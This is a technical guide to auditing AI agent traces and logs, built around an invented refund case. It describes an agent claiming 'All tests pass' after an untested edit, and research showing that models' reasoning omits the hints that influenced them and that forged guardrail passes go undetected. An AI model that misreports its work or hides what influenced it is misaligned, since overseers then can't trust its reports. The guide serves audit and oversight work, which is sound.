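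Microsoft recommends recording each guardrail check as a child span of the operation it protects. Its example code starts the span with the decision "allow" and can change it to "deny" once the evaluation finishes. If the guardrail crashes before then, the span could still show "allow", so an auditor should look for an error before accepting the decision.

A recorded pass can also be wrong. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) overrode guardrails in 25 runs of multi-agent applications, so that the trace recorded "pass" for requests the guardrail should have blocked. They asked five language models to diagnose each trace. Each model listed the bypass among its three best guesses in at most one of the 25 cases. Most of these models were small, and stronger ones may do better. But a reader who doesn't know the policy can't tell a forged pass from a real one, so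 the record should identify the criterion and preserve the content that the checker judged.

### What the checker saw

The refund trace has no retrieval span beneath the checker. If the trace is complete, the checker never fetched the policy itself. It would be easy to conclude that the checker approved the refund without seeing any policy, but someone else could have put the policy in its prompt. To rule that out, the auditor needs the recorded input to model call 3, and has to establish that:

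- The record covers the whole input, including the standing instructions and tool definitions as well as the messages. The shop could have written the refund limit into any of them.
- Nobody shortened it. OpenTelemetry allows tracing software to filter or truncate messages, so the auditor should compare the text with the input token count. Claude Code cuts inline request logs at 60 KB by default and marks the cut with `body_truncated`.
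- The message that the support agent handed over contains no policy passage.

If the checker's complete input was only "Refund $480 on order 4417. Approve?", the auditor could conclude that the checker never saw the policy. If the reply mentioned a $500 cap anyway, the auditor would have reason to doubt that the record was complete, although the model could also have invented the number.

In this run, the checker's input contains a policy passage from version 3. The checker could have caught a refund of $600, but it was unlikely to detect that the version was outdated, because the agent it was checking had supplied the evidence. Its own search might not have helped either, since the same query could have returned version 3 again.

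### Evaluation scores

OpenTelemetry has a standard event for the result of a check. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* call it `gen_ai.evaluation.result` and define it as the result of evaluating a model's output for quality, accuracy or other characteristics. For the refund, it might contain:

```json
{
  "gen_ai.evaluation.name": "RefundPolicyCompliance",
  "gen_ai.evaluation.score.value": 1.0,
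  "gen_ai.evaluation.score.label": "pass",
  "gen_ai.evaluation.explanation": "$480 is below the $500 limit."
}
```

The name identifies the measure and is the only attribute that every event must have. The score is a number, the label puts it into words, and the explanation is free text from the evaluator. The label matters because, as OpenTelemetry warns, a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

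An evaluation that fails to finish can still produce an event, marked with an `error.type`, so a script that counts evaluation events may overstate the number of completed checks.

The event contains much less information than Microsoft's record, with no standard attribute for the evaluator, its version or the policy it applied. In the example, the explanation happens to mention the $500 limit, which would lead an auditor to version 3. If the explanation were only "Complies with policy", the auditor could not tell which policy the evaluator had applied.

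### Before or after the action

The conventions also have no attribute that records whether the evaluation could have stopped the action. Suppose a nightly program scores the shop's replies for the day and gives model call 2 a "pass". OpenTelemetry recommends attaching the evaluation event to the evaluated span, so in a printed tree the score would appear under a call that ended before the refund. An auditor could mistake it for a check the refund had to pass.

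The event's timestamp would reveal the nightly score. Other cases are harder to tell apart:

| What happened | Check ended | Refund started | Could a "fail" have stopped the refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness waited for the result and obeyed it | 6.2 s | 6.2 s | Yes |
| The harness waited for the result but only logged it | 6.2 s | 6.2 s | No |
| The check ran alongside the refund | 6.5 s | 6.2 s | No |
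| The shop scored the run overnight | Next day | 6.2 s | No |

The first two cases produce the same times. To distinguish them, the auditor can read the harness's code or look for other runs in which the checker rejected a refund. If `issue_refund` ran after any of those rejections, the check was only advisory.

A score from the next day can still help an auditor find bad runs, but it isn't evidence that anyone took care before paying. The evaluator may also have used different information. If the nightly program had used version 4 of the policy, it would have given the refund a failing score, and an auditor might think the agent had ignored a warning that didn't exist when the refund was paid.

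### Human and automatic approvals

Version 4 requires a person to approve any refund over $200. Suppose a manager approves a $12 refund on Monday and chooses not to be asked again. On Thursday, the agent refunds $480 under that permission. Monday's approval shows that a person had the chance to see the order and the amount. For Thursday's refund, the log shows only that a person had accepted refunds in general before this one was requested. The harness allowed both refunds, but the shop would struggle to argue that a person approved the second.

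#### Claude Code

Claude Code records an approval in two places. The `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user` span, nested under the tool call, covers the wait for a permission decision. The `tool_decision` event records the outcome and its source. Despite the span's name, the wait can be for an automatic check, so the span doesn't prove that Claude Code asked a person.

Anthropic defines six values for the source:

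| Source | What happened |
|---|---|
| `config` | Claude Code decided without asking, or its request for permission failed |
| `hook` | A hook returned the decision |
| `user_permanent` | The user said yes and asked not to be prompted again |
| `user_temporary` | The user said yes once, or allowed file edits or reads for the rest of the session |
| `user_reject` | The user said no |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt without answering |

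The value `config` covers eight reasons, including a company policy, a user's own rule, an earlier grant for the session and an automatic classifier's verdict. Anthropic says the value doesn't indicate which one applied.

Different kinds of session also log the same approvals differently. Suppose a user permanently allows a command, and Claude Code then runs it 49 more times. An interactive session logs one `user_permanent` decision and 49 `config` decisions, while a session that a program started through the Agent SDK logs 50 `user_permanent` decisions. An auditor who took each `user_permanent` entry for a separate answer from the user would overcount the user's decisions by 49.

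Since version 2.1.301, the event has also recorded the permission mode and the classifier's verdict. Two of the verdicts, `no_verdict` and `unavailable`, mean Claude Code denied the call because the classifier gave no usable answer, so they don't show that the call was dangerous. Some earlier versions could send another event, `safety_event`, which recorded whether a grant was for one call or the whole session and where a rule came from. Anthropic removed it in version 2.1.312, so newer logs lack those details.

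Approving a tool call can also change its arguments, so the parameters on `tool_decision` may differ from those on `tool_result`. If a manager cut a refund from $480 to $200 while approving it, the auditor would need both events to see that the manager had changed the amount.

The identity on the event may not be the approver's. Anthropic says Claude Code takes this identity from the credential used to reach the model. When an application serves many people through one account, every event carries that account's identity. Developers can add the end user's identity to each request. But if a manager approves a customer's refund, the end user would probably be the customer, so the shop would have to record the manager's name separately.

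The log should also preserve the text the approver saw on the screen. A prompt such as "Allow issue_refund?", with no amount, would give the manager little to judge. The time taken to approve is a rough guide to whether the approver read the request, since a person who approved a 200-line script after 0.8 seconds can't have read it.

#### Office agents

Anthropic's agents for Microsoft Office put the approval directly on the span for the tool call, in an attribute called `tool.accept_decision`. Anthropic gives it three values:

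| Value | Meaning | What the auditor still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| `manual` | The user approved this action | What the user saw before approving |
| `auto_accept` | The user had given standing approval earlier | When, and for which actions |
| `deferred` | The agent queued the action for later review | Whether anyone reviewed it, and with what result |

This is clearer than `config` because it separates a specific approval from a standing one. No attribute in the published list links an `auto_accept` to the earlier grant. For a deferred edit in Word, the auditor can look for the events the agent records when it applies an edit and when someone reviews a proposed one.

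The log keeps only the first 4,000 characters of a tool's input. If a user approved a longer script by hand, the auditor can confirm the approval but can't read everything the user approved.

### What the agent claims and what it did

Agents usually end a task by describing their work. The statement "All tests pass" shows that the model wrote those words. A span for the test command, with its exit status and output, shows what the tests found. The two can disagree even when the agent did run the tests, as in this invented log:

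```text
10:02:11  Bash    npm test       3 tests failed
10:03:40  Edit    src/auth.ts
10:04:02  Bash    npm test       exit status 0
10:04:30  Edit    src/auth.ts
10:04:41  Reply   "All tests pass."
```

The reply was true of the code as it stood at 10:04:02. The agent then edited the file again, and no test ran on the final version. An auditor who searched only for a successful test command would have accepted the claim.

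To support the claim, the trace must include the full command, its exit status, its output and the order of the edits around it. The output matters because some test programs can be set to report success even when they find no tests.

In Claude Code, the auditor compares the agent's text in `assistant_response` with the outcome of the command in `tool_result`. Separate settings control whether the log includes the text of the reply and the text of the command. If only the reply setting is on, the auditor can read "All tests pass" and see that a shell command succeeded just before, but can't tell whether that command was a test.

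The Office agents' traces have the opposite gap. They contain the tool inputs but omit the agent's replies. In Excel, each tool span can record how many cells the agent wrote. If a user complains that the agent claimed to have updated 200 rows, the trace can show that the agent wrote to no cells, but the evidence of the claim has to come from the user's copy of the conversation.

### Reasoning text as testimony

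Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor should treat this text as the agent's own account of why it acted, which may be incomplete or wrong, even though it can look like the best evidence.

An auditor may not get the model's reasoning at all. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can log the full reasoning. A provider that runs the model itself may return only a summary, and if something is missing, the auditor can't tell whether the model or the summary left it out. Claude Code redacts the reasoning even from its logs of complete requests and responses. OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the number of reasoning tokens, which at least shows that the model reasoned and roughly how much.

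Asking the model for its reasoning afterwards can't replace a record of that reasoning, because the model would write a new explanation instead of retrieving the old one. It may also refuse, and Claude Code's logs include a refusal category called `reasoning_extraction`.

#### How often the reasoning omits an influence

Researchers usually test whether reasoning text is faithful by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen's team found the reasoning faithful only 25% of the time for some kinds of hint.

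Young gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
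| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A log that kept only the final answers would have lost every mention of the hint in more than half the cases. The loss varied by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

The remaining 11.8% is less certain because a word search misses paraphrases and counts words such as "source" and "pattern" that a model might use for other reasons. The choice of method can greatly affect the result. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier classified 69.7% of reasoning as faithful and another classified 82.6% as faithful.

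#### When the influence comes from a tool

In Young's experiment the hint came with the question, but agents often get information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's own views, worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in a tool result.

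When an answer matched the user's views, Gema and colleagues checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those views. All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence of those views came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. The models were also less open about tailoring when they had to infer the views from raw material, such as emails, than when they had a plain summary.

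Instructions did not reliably fix this. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. The gap between how open the models were about user messages and about tool results narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mainly because they became less open about the user's messages.

These results are a reason for caution about the agent's account of the refund, because the outdated policy also reached the model through a tool. They don't carry over directly, though, because the experiment concerned opinions. Some answers may also have matched the user's views by chance, since they did so in only 43% to 58% of cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Written reasoning is therefore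 likely to be more reliable when the agent works through a long calculation than when it only has to see that $480 is less than $500.

If the reasoning in model call 2 includes "the limit is $500", the auditor has a good lead and can look for that passage in the prompt. If the reasoning doesn't mention the policy, the auditor shouldn't rule out the policy. Resending the same prompt with version 4 in place of version 3 would be a better test.

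## What the common schemas record by default

An auditor needs the text of the prompt to compare the agent's reasoning with the policy passage, but a standard tracing library with default settings usually records the names, times and counts of a run and none of its text. The trace's contents depend on those settings and on the library's schema, which is the set of attribute names and rules it follows.

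### Requirement levels

The GenAI conventions give each attribute on a span one of four requirement levels:

| Level | When tracing software records the attribute |
|---|---|
| Required | On every span of that kind |
| Conditionally Required | Whenever a stated condition holds, for example that the step ended in an error |
| Recommended | By default, if the value is readily available |
| Opt-In | Only if someone turns it on |

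In OpenTelemetry's text of April 2026, the attributes that matter most to an auditor had these levels:

| Attribute | What it records | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of step | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The model's provider | Required on model calls |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the harness asked for | Conditionally Required |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | The agent that ran | Conditionally Required on agent spans |
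| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | The document store the agent searched | Conditionally Required |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that replied | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The standing instructions | Opt-In |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The messages sent to the model | Opt-In |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | The model's reply | Opt-In |
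| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The inputs to the tool | Opt-In |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The tool's output | Opt-In |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | The documents a search returned | Opt-In |

Tracing software must record what kind of step ran and which provider's model it called, but by default it leaves out everything the model and the tools read or wrote. The list of retrieved documents is also opt-in, even though it may contain only IDs and scores. With default settings, the shop's trace would show that the agent searched `shop-policies` but not which policy it found.

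A trace can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still be nearly useless to an auditor. Every tool span must have only one attribute, `gen_ai.operation.name`, with the value `execute_tool`. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the tool's name both as an attribute and in the span's name, but a library can skip both. The span for a $480 refund could then look the same as the span for a weather lookup, except for the timestamps.

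### Versions and renamed attributes

In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the GenAI conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release by August 21. On December 4, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) described everything in the repository as still marked "Development", which means attribute names can change. Messages, instructions and tool arguments were still opt-in.

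OpenTelemetry's old attribute list now labels every GenAI attribute as moved. Wang explains that the old definitions are deprecated only because of the move, so an auditor shouldn't fault a trace for using them.

OpenTelemetry data can include a schema URL, which identifies the version of the conventions the data follows. In June, the front page of OpenTelemetry's new repository had only "TODO" in place of the schema URL. An export normally also gives the tracing library and its version, which for now are a better guide to the conventions used.

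The conventions had already changed a great deal before the move. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), from a database company, lists the changes by version:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`, and three attributes for instructions, inputs and outputs replaced a separate event for each message |
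| 1.38 | An event for evaluation results, and attributes for tool definitions and tool call details |
| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | A span for retrieval, and counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | The tool's name in the name of every tool span, a count of reasoning tokens, a span for workflows, and separate spans for remote and local agents |

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the shop called Anthropic's models in May and June, and the shop switched to version 1.37 on June 1. It made 30,000 calls in each month. The auditor runs this query:

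```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM spans
WHERE attributes['gen_ai.provider.name'] = 'anthropic'
```

The answer is 30,000, because the spans from May have `gen_ai.system` instead. The query reports no error, and the auditor might conclude that the shop started using Anthropic's models in June. A safer query accepts either name:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM spans
WHERE coalesce(attributes['gen_ai.provider.name'],
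               attributes['gen_ai.system']) = 'anthropic'
```

This works for Anthropic, but some values changed along with the attribute. OpenTelemetry lists xAI as `xai` under the old attribute and `x_ai` under the new one.

Old names also appear in new logs. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format unless the user sets `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. This protects existing dashboards, but two programs in the same company can produce different names at the same time. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, reported in a May talk, *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, that OpenTelemetry's own Python libraries still defaulted to a format derived from version 1.28. He also warned that language models asked to write tracing code are likely to use the old names,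 since most existing code does.

Searching by span name can miss tool calls or count them twice. A search for spans named exactly `execute_tool` would miss one named `execute_tool issue_refund`. If the payment tool ran on an MCP server, the span would be named `tools/call issue_refund`, and the client and server could each record one. If both did, an auditor who counted the spans with that name would count a single refund twice.

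A newer version can also record less. OpenTelemetry's earlier text listed `gen_ai.response.model` among the attributes of an agent's span, but its text from the end of April no longer lists it for a remote agent. Unless the export includes the remote agent's own model calls, the auditor can learn at most which model the caller requested.

The changes have continued since the move. The April text uses `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens` for tokens written to the provider's cache, but Holloran's December example replaces `cache_creation` with `cache_write`. According to Wang, the new repository also covers planning steps and operations on an agent's memory, which had no standard operation names in April.

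### OpenInference and translation between schemas

Several companies invented their own conventions for language models before OpenTelemetry had usable ones. One of these older schemas is Arize's OpenInference, whose attribute names for model calls begin with `llm.` instead of OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.`. *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* illustrates the problem of inconsistent names with one team that calls a field `prompt` and another that calls it `input.text`. Every tool that reads both has to keep a list of equivalents.

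OpenInference also has a different default for content, as its libraries record inputs and outputs unless a developer hides them, for example with the setting `OPENINFERENCE_HIDE_INPUTS`. An auditor is therefore more likely to find a prompt's text in an OpenInference trace, provided the search uses OpenInference's attribute names.

Software often translates between the two schemas before an auditor sees the trace. Arize's commercial platform converts `gen_ai.*` spans to OpenInference when they arrive. Groves describes a translation inside the application, where OpenInference's adapter for some agent frameworks replaces their correct GenAI attributes with `llm.*` ones. Langfuse's adapter replaces older GenAI attributes with `langfuse.*` ones. A storage system that expects GenAI names may then display an empty prompt, even though the agent sent the full text. Groves notes that mismatched names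 produce zeros in dashboards without an error message.

Translation can also lose distinctions. OpenInference usually records the model in `llm.model_name`, which holds one name. In the refund run, the harness requested Fable 5 for model call 2 and Opus 4.8 replied. A converter that filled `llm.model_name` from the requested model would erase the evidence of the fallback.

Other tools change the structure or the data types. According to Groves, OpenLIT, a tracing library that otherwise follows the conventions closely, records tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of giving each its own child span. The refund would then have no span with its own start time, so an auditor could not tell from the spans whether the checker finished first. Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, uses the right names but sends every value as text. When a database compares text, "900" comes after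 "1000", so a search for model calls with more than 1,000 input tokens would also return calls with 900.

OpenInference can now write both sets of names. Its *GenAI Conformance* describes this option and a test that runs OpenInference's libraries against simulated model providers. The test checks the resulting traces with Weaver, OpenTelemetry's program for comparing attributes with the official list. Groves recommends Weaver for companies that write their own tracing code. Weaver can find a misspelled attribute or a number stored as text, but it can't check whether the recorded value is true.

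### Capture settings in different products

Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK leave content out unless someone turns it on, with separate settings for different kinds of text. OpenAI's Agents API traces runs by default, and its trace viewer shows the recorded inputs and outputs. If the shop had built its agent on OpenAI's platform with default settings, the trace would probably include the $480 and the outdated policy, whereas the Claude Agent SDK's defaults would leave both out.

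Many other libraries follow OpenTelemetry and use an environment variable to control content, but its name and values vary. Greptime gives `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, set to `true`. Holloran, writing seven months later, gives `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, with four possible values:

| Value | Where the text goes |
|---|---|
| `NO_CONTENT` (the default) | Nowhere |
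| `SPAN_ONLY` | Attributes on the span |
| `EVENT_ONLY` | A separate event |
| `SPAN_AND_EVENT` | Both |

If an updated library reads only the new name, a company that still sets the old one will stop recording content, possibly without noticing.

Companies can store events with their logs, apart from their traces. Under the event option, an auditor who requests only the traces could therefore receive no text and conclude that the company never recorded any. Python users can also turn events off, and in OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util* that setting overrides the one for content. A developer who chose `EVENT_ONLY` and separately turned events off would apparently not record the text anywhere.

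A setting in a configuration file is therefore weak evidence of what the log contains. NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit for checking what goes into and comes out of a model, has a setting for recording content in its configuration file, but the environment variable can override it in either direction. The GitHub user julianocosta89 turned on content recording in OpenTelemetry's own demonstration application and reported that the spans still had no messages. A better check is to send the agent a message containing an unusual phrase and look for that phrase in the exported file.

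### The refund trace without content

Suppose the shop's tracing library recorded every Required, Conditionally Required and Recommended attribute but no opt-in ones. This is more than the shop's harness did, since it logged only the requested models. The main remaining details of the refund run would be (with invented token counts):

```text
invoke_agent support_agent       8.4 s
├── chat claude-fable-5          1.6 s   replied: claude-fable-5    1,900 tokens in
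├── retrieval shop-policies      0.3 s
├── execute_tool get_order       0.2 s
├── chat claude-fable-5          2.1 s   replied: claude-opus-4-8   3,100 tokens in
├── invoke_agent checker         2.0 s
│   └── chat claude-fable-5      1.9 s   replied: claude-fable-5      900 tokens in
├── execute_tool issue_refund    0.6 s   call ID: call_R7
└── chat claude-fable-5          1.5 s   replied: claude-opus-4-8   3,300 tokens in
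```

The trace contains no amount, order number, policy version or verdict from the checker. It answers only some of the five audit questions:

| Audit question | Answered? | What the auditor can tell |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do, and which part acted? | Mostly | The support agent issued a refund after looking up an order and calling a checker |
| With which inputs did each action run? | No | Nothing about the order or the amount |
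| What information did the model have? | No | Only that the agent searched the policy store and looked up an order |
| Which model produced each reply? | Yes | Opus 4.8 answered two calls meant for Fable 5 |
| Which checks came before the action, and what did they find? | Partly | A checker finished before the refund began, but its verdict is missing |

An auditor can infer a little more from the token counts. The checker received 900 tokens, far more than a request to approve a refund would need on its own. The rest could be a policy passage or the checker's standing instructions.

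Counting model spans is not a reliable way to count model requests. Holloran notes that a model span should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, so four spans don't prove that the harness sent exactly four requests.

### The case for leaving content out

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for its default: storage costs, legal requirements, and the need for different access rules for operational data and users' data. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

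Agent traces make the privacy problem worse because each prompt repeats most of the one before. The customer's message about order 4417 is in the inputs to model calls 1, 2 and 4, so a full trace contains at least three copies. Suppose an agent opens a settings file containing a password just after the fifth of 40 model calls. If the harness only adds to the prompt, the password is in the tool's result and the next 35 inputs, and someone who later has to delete it must find all 36 copies.

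A store of full traces also attracts attackers. It gathers text from every system the agent can read, such as customer emails, order records and internal policies, which the company may otherwise keep in separate databases with separate permissions. An attacker who couldn't break into any of those databases could still steal their contents from the tracing system. Programs that search for card numbers and similar patterns can remove some of this text before export, but they don't recognize everything sensitive.

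### The case for keeping content

A company has to decide to record a run before it happens. The auditor of the $480 refund needs the text from that run, and changing the settings later can't recover it.

Leaving content out can also hurt the people whose privacy it protects. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the prompt may be the best evidence that the agent worked from an outdated policy. Without the prompt, the customer can only show that the refusal happened, and the shop can't easily tell whether other customers had the same problem.

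Copying the order, the customer's message and the policy into the trace is useful, even though it adds risk and the shop keeps all three in its own systems. Those records can change, and the shop overwrote version 3 of the policy after the refund. Its other systems also don't record what the harness put in the prompt.

Most of the privacy objections concern who can read the text and how long it is kept. They are good reasons to keep prompts out of a tracing system that every engineer can open, but weaker reasons to record nothing about an action that moves money or can't be undone, even if no law requires logs. An auditor would rarely need the text from a chatbot that only suggests recipes, so leaving it out is probably better.

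### Storing content separately

OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text of runs separately from the traces. Engineers can then use the traces freely, while an auditor gets permission to read the text of particular runs. Greptime says most teams end up with this arrangement in production, though it sells a database that can serve as the separate store.

The April text describes how a tracing library can support this. The developer supplies a hook, and the library passes it the instructions, inputs and outputs of each model call, together with the span. The hook uploads the text and writes the reference onto the span. For model call 2, the span might gain two attributes with names the shop has made up:

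```json
{
  "shop.content.file": "refund-agent/call-2-full.json",
  "shop.content.delete_after_days": 400
}
```

The hook should work even if the content settings are off, so the store can contain text that the spans lack. It should also run whether or not sampling keeps the span, so the prompts may survive even if the sampler drops the refund trace. The auditor can then use them only if each stored file includes the trace ID and the time.

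The hook can also change the text, for example by removing a customer's address. If the library also records content on the spans, it should do so after the hook runs, so both copies may contain the edited version. An auditor should ask what the hook changes before treating either copy as the model's exact input.

The hook also doesn't receive the arguments that the harness used to run the tool. It receives the refund request as the model wrote it, in the reply to model call 2, and the tool's result, in the input to model call 4. If a currency hook had changed $48 to $480, the separate store would contain only the $48 request, unless the result included the amount. The shop would have to store the executed arguments itself.

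The shop also has to decide how long to keep each part of a trace. Suppose it keeps traces for a year but deletes the text after 30 days to protect its customers. An auditor who arrives in the third month will find a reference to a file that no longer exists. The shop could instead keep the text of runs that issued a refund for at least as long as a customer can dispute the payment, and delete most other text after 30 days.

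## What is lost between the agent and the exported log

A shop can turn on content recording (most libraries leave it off by default) and still give the auditor an incomplete trace. Each span passes through several stages before it reaches the auditor's file:

```text
recording → sampling → queue → exporter → collector → storage → download
└──── inside the agent's process ─────┘
```

Some losses are visible in the exported file, but others leave the auditor with a trace that looks complete, or with no trace at all.

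### Recording

Tracing libraries limit the size of a span so that faulty code can't fill the computer's memory. OpenTelemetry's *Common specification concepts* sets a default limit of 128 attributes per span, with no limit on their length unless developers set one. Once a span reaches its attribute limit, the library discards further attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* sets the same default limit for a span's events and links.

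The library must make the number of discarded attributes, events and links available to the exporter, so the exported span can show that something is missing. There is no such count for shortened text. If the shop sets a limit of 1,000 characters, a 5,000-character policy passage is cut to its first 1,000. The library may write a warning in its own log but doesn't have to. An auditor should suspect that text was cut if several long values have exactly the same length.

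Recording an attribute twice also loses information, because the later value normally replaces the earlier one. Suppose the shop's harness records a refund's arguments under the same name before and after a currency hook changes them. The export then contains the changed amount, $480, but not the original $48.

Claude Code's logs show where some text was cut. Anthropic says that Claude Code shortens recorded tool output to 60 KB by default and adds the original length. Tool arguments in the `tool_result` event have much lower limits of 512 characters per value and about 4,000 in total. The event also includes the arguments' full size, so an auditor can tell that a 3,000-character script has lost most of its text, but not what the missing lines did.

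### Sampling

OpenTelemetry's default sampler keeps every run, but a company with heavy traffic may keep only a share of them to save money. Suppose 12 of an agent's 200,000 runs are harmful and the company keeps 1% of runs at random. Each harmful run has a 99% chance of being dropped, so the chance of keeping at least one is:

```text
1 − 0.99^12 = 0.114, or about 11%
```

To raise the chance of keeping at least one of the 12 runs to 90%, the company would have to keep 17.5% of all its runs, or 35,000. For a 90% chance of keeping all 12, it would have to keep more than 99%.

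A random sample of traces is better for estimating how common a problem is than for investigating a single case. If a company keeps a random 1% of its 200,000 runs, an auditor who checks all 2,000 and finds no harm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 300 of the 200,000 were harmful. But if a customer disputes a particular refund, there is only a 1% chance that the company has the trace.

#### Deciding at the start of a run

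A sampler inside the agent's process decides whether to record a run before the root span exists. It uses the trace ID, the span's name and a few initial attributes, so its decision can't depend on what the agent does later. Later spans normally follow the root's decision, so the file contains either the whole run or none of it.

OpenTelemetry's example of a rule-based sampler keeps every checkout, no health checks and 10% of everything else. The shop could use a similar rule to keep every run of its support agent. Such a rule couldn't keep only the runs that issue refunds, because `issue_refund` starts 6.2 seconds into the run, long after the sampler has decided whether to keep it.

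A newer OpenTelemetry sampler, still in development, can record its sampling rate. It treats the last 14 characters of the trace ID as a random number, keeps the run if that number reaches a threshold, and writes the threshold into `tracestate`, a companion to the `traceparent` header. For a 1% sample, the entry could be `th:fd70a`, because `fd70a` is 99% of the way through the possible values. An auditor who finds this entry knows that each kept run represents about a hundred runs.

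The older ratio sampler, which the newer one is meant to replace, can leave traces incomplete. OpenTelemetry never specified the sampler's exact algorithm, so one library may keep a trace ID that another drops. If the shop's agent and its payment service each independently keep 10% of runs, only 1% of runs will be recorded by both. OpenTelemetry therefore recommends using this sampler only for root spans.

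#### Deciding after the run

A collector can instead hold a run's spans until the run seems to be over and then decide whether to keep them. It can base that decision on anything in the spans, such as an error, a long duration or the name of a tool. A rule that keeps only runs with errors would have dropped the run that refunded order 4417, because all nine of its spans ended without an error, but a rule that also keeps any run with an `issue_refund` span would have kept it.

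If 3,000 of the 200,000 runs issue refunds, the company can keep all of those and 1% of the rest by storing 4,970 runs, about 2.5% of the total. The stored runs include every harmful refund.

This requires the company to send every span to the collector, which has to hold the spans until the run finishes and estimate when that is. If a manager approves a postponed refund the next morning, the payment span may arrive after the collector has discarded the run's other spans.

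### The queue and the exporter

OpenTelemetry's batching component puts each finished span in a queue in the agent's memory. By default, it sends a batch every five seconds, or as soon as 512 spans are waiting. The queue holds 2,048 spans, and when it is full, the library drops spans.

The library cancels an export attempt after 30 seconds. If an attempt hangs that long, a process that produces more than about 68 spans a second will fill the queue. The refund run produces about one span a second, so a server handling 70 such conversations at once could lose spans. According to pkg.go.dev, the Go library can be set to wait for space in the queue instead of dropping spans, but a blocked collector could then slow down the agents.

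#### When the process dies

An exporter receives only finished spans. Suppose someone restarts the server 6.5 seconds into the refund run, killing the agent's process, and the last batch left at 5.0 seconds:

| Span | State at 6.5 seconds | In the export? |
|---|---|---|
| model call 1, policy retrieval, get_order, model call 2 | Finished and sent | Yes |
| model call 3, checker | Finished, waiting in the queue | No |
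| issue_refund | Running | No |
| support_agent | Running | No |
| model call 4 | Not started | No |

The auditor receives four orphan spans because their parent span never finished, which is good evidence that the run ended badly. But no span shows the check or the refund, even though the payment company may already have received the request and paid. If the shop recorded content, the reply in model call 2 at least contains the refund request.

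OpenTelemetry also has a simple processor that sends each span as soon as it finishes, which takes many more network requests. It would probably have saved the checker's spans, but not the `issue_refund` span, which was still running.

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code process that exits normally tries to send any unsent data, but only for a short time, so spans can still be lost if the collector is slow. Developers can shorten the five-second export interval so that less data is waiting when a process ends.

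#### Errors that do not stop the agent

The Claude Agent SDK runs Claude Code as a separate process, which exports directly to the collector. Anthropic says that if the collector is unreachable or rejects the data, the agent runs normally and Claude Code drops the data without reporting an error to the application. Since version 2.1.179, developers can set `CLAUDE_CODE_OTEL_DIAG_STDERR=1` to receive these errors.

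This default makes sense for debugging, because a broken tracing system shouldn't stop an agent from helping customers. It is harder to defend for an agent that pays out money. A shop that has to explain every refund could configure its harness to block refunds while exports are failing.

Some companies use a script to supply the password for their collector. According to Anthropic, if the script fails, nothing more from the session reaches the collector until the script works again. A settings file in a code repository can also turn off the export of traces or events, unless an administrator or the person starting Claude Code has set the same option. An auditor who finds no traces from a project should check that file before concluding that nobody used the agent there.

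### Redaction

Text can also change just before it leaves the process. Mistral's *Data redaction* describes how the French AI company removes personal data and secrets from exported spans. Its software searches the text for known patterns, under one of four policies:

| Policy | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Default | API tokens, email addresses, sequences that look like card numbers, and IPv4 internet addresses |
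| Strict | All values under sensitive names, all lists and other structured values, and secrets it recognizes in the rest |
| None | Nothing |
| Custom | Whatever the developer's own code selects |

The default policy keeps the attributes' names and structure, so an auditor can still see what kind of data each one held. The strict policy erases most prompts and replies, which makes it a poor choice for a log meant to explain decisions.

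Even the default policy can remove the evidence an auditor needs. Suppose the shop's agent sends a refund confirmation to the wrong customer. If the software replaces every email address with the same placeholder, the auditor can't tell that the address the agent used differed from the right customer's. The software might also remove a 16-digit order number because it looks like a card number.

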